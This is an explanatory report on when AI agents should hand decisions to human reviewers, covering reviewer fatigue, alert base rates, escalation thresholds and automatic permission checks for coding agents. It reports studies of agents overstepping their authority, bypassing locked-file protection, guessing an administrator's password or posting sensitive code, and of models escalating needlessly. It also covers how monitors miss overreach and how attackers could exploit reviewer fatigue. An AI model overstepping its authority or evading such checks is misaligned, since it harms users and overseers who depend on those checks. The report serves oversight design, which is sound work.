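*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds their capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, reliability falls to 60% by the 45th request and reaches the floor at the 65th. The paper applied this model to 125 coding actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of the actions let 42% through. With a capacity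 of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when escalating everything.

The percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers, because the paper assumes the fatigue curve and uses deliberately difficult actions. The finding that the best rate is below 100% also follows from the assumed curve. The comparison is still useful. Without fatigue, and with a missed catastrophe weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy for the same guard was to escalate almost everything.

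An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the same simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalated 26% let it through only after the attacker had added about 100.

The threshold could also change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model reviewers who improve as they warm up and then tire. Their system takes into account how many cases a reviewer has already handled when deciding whether to send another. In image classification tests, it beat methods that ignore fatigue, though again with simulated reviewers. At the retailer, such a system might send a reviewer fewer borderline refunds at the end of a long day.

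The cost of asking rises with workload too, because requests have to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + v²) / 2] × average review time

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time already taken up, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If v is 1 and a review takes 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4.5 minutes at 90% and 9.5 minutes at 95%. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when the queue is long, it is rational for reviewers to check only the riskier outputs and spend less time on each. So c rises and q falls on the busiest days.

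A question also delays every other question in the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that ranking questions by looking at each task separately can't always give the best order. In simulations, its method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut the average cost by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

In practice, the retailer would have to try several thresholds and compare the results. They might look like this, with invented figures:

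| Requests a day | Harmful actions among them | Share of those that reviewers stop | Harmful actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |
| 200 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 60% | 5.7 |

A thousand requests a day would stop no more harm than fifty.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that is 99% sure of each of 20 steps has only about an 82% chance of getting all of them right, if the errors are independent. The threshold therefore needs to apply to the whole task. Shaikh's version of the rule does this, using c, L and q as before and four new symbols:

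- T is the number of steps in the task.
- t is the number of the current step.
- B is the current probability that the finished task will be right, given everything that has happened so far.
- k is the cost of each further step, such as computing time.

If the agent finishes the task itself, it pays for the remaining steps and risks an error, at an expected cost of (T − t)k + (1 − B)L. If it hands the task over now, the expected cost is c + (1 − q)L. It should hand over when

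B < q − c/L + (T − t)k/L

This is the earlier threshold plus a term for the remaining work. Handing over is more attractive at the start, when the agent would still have to do most of the steps. At the last step, the extra term is zero.

But the formula compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of continuing for a while and deciding later. In Shaikh's simulation, the junior model was right 60% of the time and the senior 90%, over 40 steps. The formula gave a threshold of 83% at the first step, so the junior handed over 62% of tasks almost immediately. The best policy kept the threshold below 10% until the final step, then raised it to 75%. It handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the formula, and was right more often (96.0% against 93.4%) at a lower cost. Waiting was worthwhile because each step cost little and provided more evidence.

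Shaikh's test on real models also suggests that evidence from early in a task is weak. At the start of a programming task, the estimate of success was little better than chance at telling future successes from future failures. By the end, it ranked a success above a failure about 76% of the time. That test used a constant threshold, so the policy that did best in the simulation remains untried on real models.

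Waiting is also much safer for an agent that writes an answer than for one that moves money. Nothing happens in Shaikh's tasks until the answer is complete, but a refund agent can do harm halfway through. For the refund agent, T should be the last step before the payment. The agent can then look up the order and check the courier's records before applying the threshold q − c/L.

Each time an agent searches for missing information and fails, the next search is less likely to succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives a formula for that chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has about a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. After a few failures, the agent should usually ask.

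### When harm is rare

A monitor often provides only an alert, and the probability that an alert is real depends on how common harm is. The invented retailer has 10 harmful actions among 10,000 a day. Suppose it can choose between two monitors:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions caught | 90% | 70% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alerts a day | 109 | 17 |
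| Real alerts among them | 9 (8%) | 7 (41%) |
| Reviewer time at 30 seconds an alert | 0.9 hours | 0.14 hours |
| Reviewer time at 5 minutes an alert | 9.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Harmful actions missed a day | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful actions missed a year | 365 | 1,095 |

Monitor A flags only 1% of harmless actions, but 1% of 9,990 is about 100 false alarms, far more than the 9 real alerts. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software.

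Monitor A may still be the better choice, because it catches two more harmful actions a day than Monitor B. It also produces 92 more alerts, or 46 per extra catch, so it costs less overall if a harmful action costs more than 46 times as much as reading an alert. With L = 100c it is clearly worth having, even though 92% of its alerts are false. The advantage may disappear if the extra alerts tire the reviewer. If the reviewer recognises 75% of the real alerts from Monitor A and 95% of those from Monitor B, the two stop almost the same number of harmful actions, 6.75 and 6.65 a day.

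Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, deals with the same problem. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes how an observer sets a criterion, the amount of evidence needed to report a signal, and can adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. Combining the basic rule with the base rate gives the criterion for a monitor with a perfect reviewer. It should flag an action when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one:

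(harmless actions per harmful action) × c / (L − c)

For the retailer with L = 100c, the ratio is 999 × 1/99, or about 10. If harm were ten times rarer, the evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely with harm as without it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real deployments do, so the share of alerts that are real is much higher in a test. If half the cases in a test were harmful, 99% of Monitor A's alerts would be real, compared with 8% at the retailer.

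### Costs that nobody can estimate

*Act or Escalate?* assumes that the costs are known and fixed, but acknowledges that in practice they may be neither. The retailer may not know whether exposing a customer's record would cost it $50 or $5,000. If a question costs $1, the threshold is 98% at the lower figure and 99.98% at the higher one. An agent that is 90% sure should ask either way. But an agent that is right 99.9% of the time probably takes most of its actions with a true p between those two thresholds, where whether it should ask depends on which figure is correct.

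An organisation can get round this by starting from the number of alerts its reviewers can handle. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose an alarm threshold. A deployer can state the benefits and costs and maximise the difference, or it can set a limit on false alarms and catch as much as possible within it. If the retailer's staff can read 50 alerts a day, the monitor can flag at most about 0.5% of harmless actions. Some monitors can't meet such a limit. If 1% of harmless actions receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%. The paper also warns that a limit on the average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group, such as customers who pay in a foreign currency.

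Organisations can also set the threshold by starting from a reliability target. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the oversight policy that meets a target with the least human review, then check it on cases not used to choose it. They tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. An agent's unaided accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review it will need.

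Both methods involve a judgement about how much harm costs compared with review, even if nobody writes it down. If the retailer stops reviewing after 50 alerts, and the 51st has a 2% chance of being real, leaving it unread makes sense only if a harmful action costs less than 50 times as much as a review.

The threshold is even harder to set for rare catastrophes. Suppose one kind of mistake would cost the retailer $50 million. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the expected loss is $50, and the agent should ask a question that costs $1. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is 50 cents, and the agent shouldn't ask. At 10,000 actions a day, the mistake would happen about four times a year at the higher rate and about once every 27 years at the lower rate. A year without a catastrophe would be good evidence against the higher rate, but it couldn't confirm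 the lower one.

In an average, one loss that bankrupts the company also counts the same as many small losses with the same total. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. A policy that breaches the limit is rejected, however low its average cost. Someone still has to estimate the losses in those worst cases, usually from very little data.

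Clustered errors cause a different problem, because the formulas treat each action as independent. The retailer's 3,650 harmful actions a year might come at 10 a day, or all on one day after a fault in currency conversion. The average is the same, but reviewers who can manage 109 alerts a day can't manage thousands. The agent's estimates would also be wrong in the same direction for every affected refund. A threshold on p offers little protection here, and the retailer would have to rely on its limits on running totals. Once a reviewer has confirmed one such error, the agent should become less confident about similar refunds and ask about them.

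### The case for outright prohibitions

Some rules apply however confident the agent is. CISA and its partner agencies, for example, want a person to approve every high-impact action in advance. A deployer can go further and forbid an action. A prohibition doesn't depend on an estimate of p, so if software enforces it, an overconfident agent can't get past it. Prohibitions also suit actions that could cause losses the business couldn't survive, because an average means little for such losses.

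The usual reply is that a prohibition also implies a cost ratio. The basic formula gives a threshold of 100% only if asking costs nothing or a mistake costs an infinite amount. No retailer treats the cost of a mistake as infinite, since it would then have to spend any sum to remove the smallest risk. Suppose the retailer forbids its agent to make refunds of $5,000 or more, and staff handle each $5,000 refund at a cost of $20. If the staff make no mistakes, the rule saves money only if the agent would get more than one in 250 of these refunds wrong. If the agent would get one in 1,000 wrong, the retailer spends $20 to avoid an expected loss of $5.

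Some prohibitions involve no such trade-off. Elkan shows that an option is never worth choosing if another is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be. For example, a refund agent has no legitimate reason to delete its payment log, so forbidding the deletion blocks no legitimate work.

For other actions, the implied ratio is a useful check on what a prohibition costs, but it is a weak reason to lift the prohibition when nobody can estimate p to within a factor of 100. The retailer knows the $20 cost, but the $5 depends on an error rate it may have guessed. Prohibitions therefore make most sense where the possible loss is huge, the estimate of p is poor and doing without the action costs little.

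Requiring approval for an action is weaker than forbidding it. If reviewers let through 10% of the harmful requests they see, 10% of the risk remains. For an action that could ruin the business, the retailer should withhold the credentials from the agent, so that a tired reviewer can't approve it by mistake.

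## When the agent itself decides to ask

A deployer can also let the agent decide whether to ask. The agent judges how likely its next action is to be right, then either acts or asks a person. Deployers can encourage this by giving the agent written instructions, stating the costs, asking how confident it is, or training the model.

### Written instructions

The easiest way to get an agent to ask is to add a paragraph to its standing instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces one that lets a coding agent edit local files and run tests freely but requires it to check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people. Approval in one context does not carry over to others.

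Such instructions can have a large effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave 36 agents requests such as cancelling a passenger's flight reservation. The search tool showed one matching record but reported that there were two. In 54% of runs, the agents acted on the record they could see. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised reduced this to 9%. But the agents also acted less often when only one record matched, so part of the reduction came from general caution.

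Whether an agent stays within its authority can depend heavily on a single sentence in the prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents take actions that nobody requested while doing harmless tasks. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, compared with a rate of 17.1% without that statement. The agent may therefore be responding to the sentence rather than working out the limits from the task.

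Explicit prohibitions don't always work either. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that a written rule stopped two of three coding models from bypassing the protection on a locked file, but the third, Kimi K3, still did so in some runs.

### The threshold a model already has

A model given no instructions about when to ask still tends to ask once its doubt reaches a certain level. *Act or Escalate?* (April 2026) measured that level in eight models from four families. It used recorded human decisions, so each case had a known answer. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set of cases, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check.

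Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case with a hint about how predictable such cases are (for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan) and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the hint rose. The paper fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which it calls the model's implicit threshold.

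| Model | Implicit threshold |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A high threshold means the model asks even when it is usually right. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above half even at perfect accuracy. The figures are approximate because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily, but the differences are large, and a model's size does not predict them. The larger of the two Qwen models was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger of the two GPT-5 models was 38 percentage points less cautious than the smaller one.

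Suppose again that a question costs the retailer $1 and a wrong refund costs the amount paid (invented figures). For a $4 refund, the agent should ask if it is less than 75% sure the refund is right. An agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would usually pay when it was 60% sure, accepting an expected loss of $1.60 to save $1. One with Llama 4 Maverick's threshold would usually ask when it was 90% sure, spending $1 to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents. For a $200 refund, the right threshold is 99.5%, so even Llama 4 Maverick's would be too low. A retailer that replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how often its agent asks.

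The paper also estimated each model's self-assessed accuracy. It measured how often the model escalated without the hint, then looked up the accuracy at which the same model had escalated that often with a hint. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Because the method infers confidence from behaviour, a model that escalated less for some other reason would also count as overconfident.

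An average can hide large errors on individual tasks. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A model's confidence also did not predict how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, and still escalated most of the time.

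### Stating the costs and training the model

*Act or Escalate?* then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as a question, which makes 75% the right threshold. It also tried letting them reason at greater length before answering. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice between acting and asking:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
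| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. With reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning.

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, worked better still. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. For example, with 80% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model made the right choice every time for almost every combination of data and wording, including those with the film data, which it had not seen in training.

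It did so well because the prompt contained every number it needed. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan cases. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75% and 85%. This doesn't change the decision when a mistake is treated as 50 times as bad as a question, because the threshold is then 98% and the model asks either way. When a mistake is treated as only 4 times as bad, the made-up figure determines whether the model asks, and the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

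The training taught the model how to use an accuracy figure but not how to estimate its own accuracy. A retailer that trained its agent this way would have to supply the figure from its own records, such as the share of past damaged-furniture refunds that turned out to be correct.

### Asking for a confidence estimate

If no such records exist, the deployer can ask the agent how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that a finished software fix written by the same model would work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its fixes an average 73% chance, but only 35% worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and 22% worked, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and 27% worked.

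Telling the models to look for bugs before giving their estimates lowered those estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, they fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes. A simple statistical correction improved its calibration more, but no uniform correction helps a deployer tell which fixes are bad. The model had originally rated a good fix above a bad one only 58% of the time.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from five open-weight models that searched the web to answer hard research questions. The models stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence at the last step was higher for a successful run than for a failed one about 85% of the time, compared with only about 60% halfway through. Agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier confidence applied to a path they did not finish. Shaikh's test on programming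 tasks also found that estimates improved towards the end.

The two results differ partly because the tasks differ. A researcher can often check an answer against every clue in the question, while a software fix can look right and still fail a test the agent hasn't seen. A refund decision could resemble either task. If the courier's records show that a parcel came back, the agent has good evidence. If it has only the customer's word that a lamp arrived broken, its confidence means much less.

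Asking an agent for more detail about its uncertainty may slightly reduce task success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

### Longer tasks with real tools

Most of the eight models in *Act or Escalate?* were small or already old, and the questions they answered had only two possible answers. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick" pit stops. The agents could explore the files and ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

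Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86% to 17%. Just over half of each model's questions were relevant, but Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 only 23%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask. These scores exaggerate the problem for ordinary work, because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task.

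The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions without detecting that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better confidence estimate might help GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed to act on uncertainty it had already expressed.

*Knowing When to Stop* found the same gap between evidence and action in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models had to repair software in tests that deliberately blocked the work, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents had enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

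Giving the agent a tool for handing problems to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. All of the unsafe requests came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent made the opposite mistake and handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

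One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. The researchers added software that detected telltale errors and reminded the model to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised its escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. The model still decided whether to escalate.

Training can also improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about noticing gaps, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

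The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of more than 6,000 runs, found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway. After that, agents that got an answer of any kind did worse than if they had never asked.

However, agents can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a database task's description but no tools for exploring, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with the tools. The refund agent should therefore settle early which order the customer means, then ask about other problems as it finds them. The timing results measure task success, so they don't justify skipping a late question before an irreversible payment.

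### How often a deployed agent stops

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy examined real Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the software still required approval for each action by default. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes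 wrong. Experienced users may also have given Claude harder tasks.

The reasons an agent stops matter more to a deployer than how often it stops. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic sampled, Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches. It was clarifying a vague request in 13% and seeking approval before an action in 11%. The last figure may be low partly because the software already requested approvals itself. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

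These figures show that Claude asks more when tasks are harder, as a deployer would want, but not that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary. Claude itself classified the sessions, and nearly all involved software, where users can test the results.

### How far a deployer can rely on it

The best argument for self-escalation is that the agent may have information about its uncertainty that nobody else has. A monitor that sees only actions can record that the agent refunded order 4471, but not that the customer's message fitted two orders and the agent picked one. Li and colleagues found that, at the end of a run, a model's stated confidence separated success from failure better than measures based on the probabilities of its words. An agent can also ask about a situation that nobody thought to put in a rule.

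But an agent that wrongly believes it has permission sees no reason to ask. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum. The agent found the fix but also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. Across 6,864 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, the agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

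Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions, so agents that asked and still exceeded their authority must have asked about something else, asked too late or ignored the answer.

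An agent also can't ask about a problem that its tools don't show. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated retailer, whose lookup tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. But in the reservation test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted when the tool listed or counted a second match.

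Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools return the same output whether there are one or two matching customers, the agent can't ask more often when there are two. A stricter prompt would only make it ask more often in both cases. They instead changed the lookup so that when two customers matched, it returned neither until the agent supplied the right street address. When customers were truthful and knew their address, the agents changed no wrong accounts and completed about as many tasks as when there was only one matching customer. The invented retailer should probably check its lookup tools for this fault before rewriting its agent's instructions.

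The agent's own questions should therefore add to the outside triggers and never cancel them. A refund above $200 should go to a reviewer even if the agent is 99.9% sure. In an invented example, outside triggers catch 6 of the retailer's 10 harmful actions a day, and the agent would ask about 4 of the 10. If the two overlap only by chance, about 2.4 harmful actions a day get past both. If the agent asks only about cases that the triggers already catch, 4 get past, the same number as with the triggers alone.

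## How well people and automatic checks screen an agent's actions

Sending a risky action to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer recognises the risk. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people recognise risky actions in Claude Code. The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic check that now reviews commands by default blocked 89% of the same commands.

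### The study of 1,053 testers

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

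Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which the tester and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so a person clicking through prompts would have been a poor backstop for the check.

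The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach their 50th prompt sooner, so some of the drop could be a difference between testers unless the vendor fixed the position of the dangerous prompt in advance.

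Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is more troubling than the later decline. Tiredness can't explain much of that early failure. The testers may not have read the command, may not have understood it, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

The study's main gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

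### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Either figure on its own is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, has an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (99%) and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which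 an agent overreached.

A deployer that records only approvals can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. It also needs to know how the reviewer handles actions already known to be harmful.

The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had similar rules.

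Users reject whole plans much more often, 39% of the time. A plan is a larger decision in plain language, and users often have an opinion about it. But they can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate suggests that users read plans, which they must do to notice a harmful one, but not that they would notice it.

### How the two-stage check works

The check examines only some of the agent's actions. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, fixed rules let the agent read and search files freely. They also let it edit files inside the project, because version control keeps a history of those edits that people can review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the check.

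A language model then reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a minority need the slower reasoning.

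Anthropic doesn't give the model that checks the agent's actions the agent's explanations or tool output. It leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision, and the tool output because it might contain an attacker's instructions. The model was worse at catching overreach when it was given both.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
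| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If these rates applied to the invented retailer's 10,000 daily actions, each day the second stage would remove about 810 false alarms and let through one more harmful action. That would be worthwhile if a harmful action cost the retailer less than about 780 times as much as a false alarm.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, of which the check missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, and unnoticed overreach may be harder for a check to catch too.

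In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. It accepted apparent approval without establishing whether that approval covered the particular action. Anthropic tried changing the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

The rule that a person takes over after repeated blocks is a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. After several blocks, the person has much more reason to be suspicious than with an ordinary prompt. The rule doesn't help with actions that the check wrongly allows, since those don't count as blocks.

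### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers wrote 128 prompts asking Claude Code to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and how much was at stake.

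For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. Each prompt came with a list of what the agent was allowed to change, and any change outside the list counted as harmful.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Harmful | Harmful and allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
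| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the check examined | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 that it did not examine | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

The unexamined actions were file edits inside the project. Counting them makes sense when measuring how well the whole system protects a user, but 70.3% is the relevant figure for judging the check's own decisions.

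Ji and colleagues stress that even that isn't comparable with the 17%. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work in which an agent happened to go too far, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. As a result, the harmful command often differed from the right one only in a name. Checking the name requires knowing who owns what, and that information is often in tool output that the check isn't given.

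The result also depends heavily on one of the four kinds of task, cleaning up stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would be 64%. The experiment used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with simulated systems and one run per prompt. Claude Opus judged which actions were harmful, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Anthropic has since hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the check with synthetic cases, and improvements to the check cut its miss rate on those from 12% to 7%. The gains carried over to attacks that Anthropic never saw. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. However, neither company has published a repeat of the ambiguous tasks.

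The invented refund agent's mistakes would often resemble the ones in the stress test. A refund to the wrong Maria Lopez looks the same as a refund to the right one, apart from the account number. So the retailer should not assume that a check that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands will miss 11% of wrong refunds. It needs to test the check on the kinds of mistakes its own agent would make, and include any actions that bypass the check by design.

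### Objections to the comparison with people

Anthropic sells the product it tested, so it benefits from a favourable result. The result also depends heavily on which commands were tested, because clearly dangerous ones are the easiest to recognise. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that the check is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still let 11% through, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

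Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the check off. The result is good evidence that those models resist such attacks, but it provides very little evidence about how well the check works.

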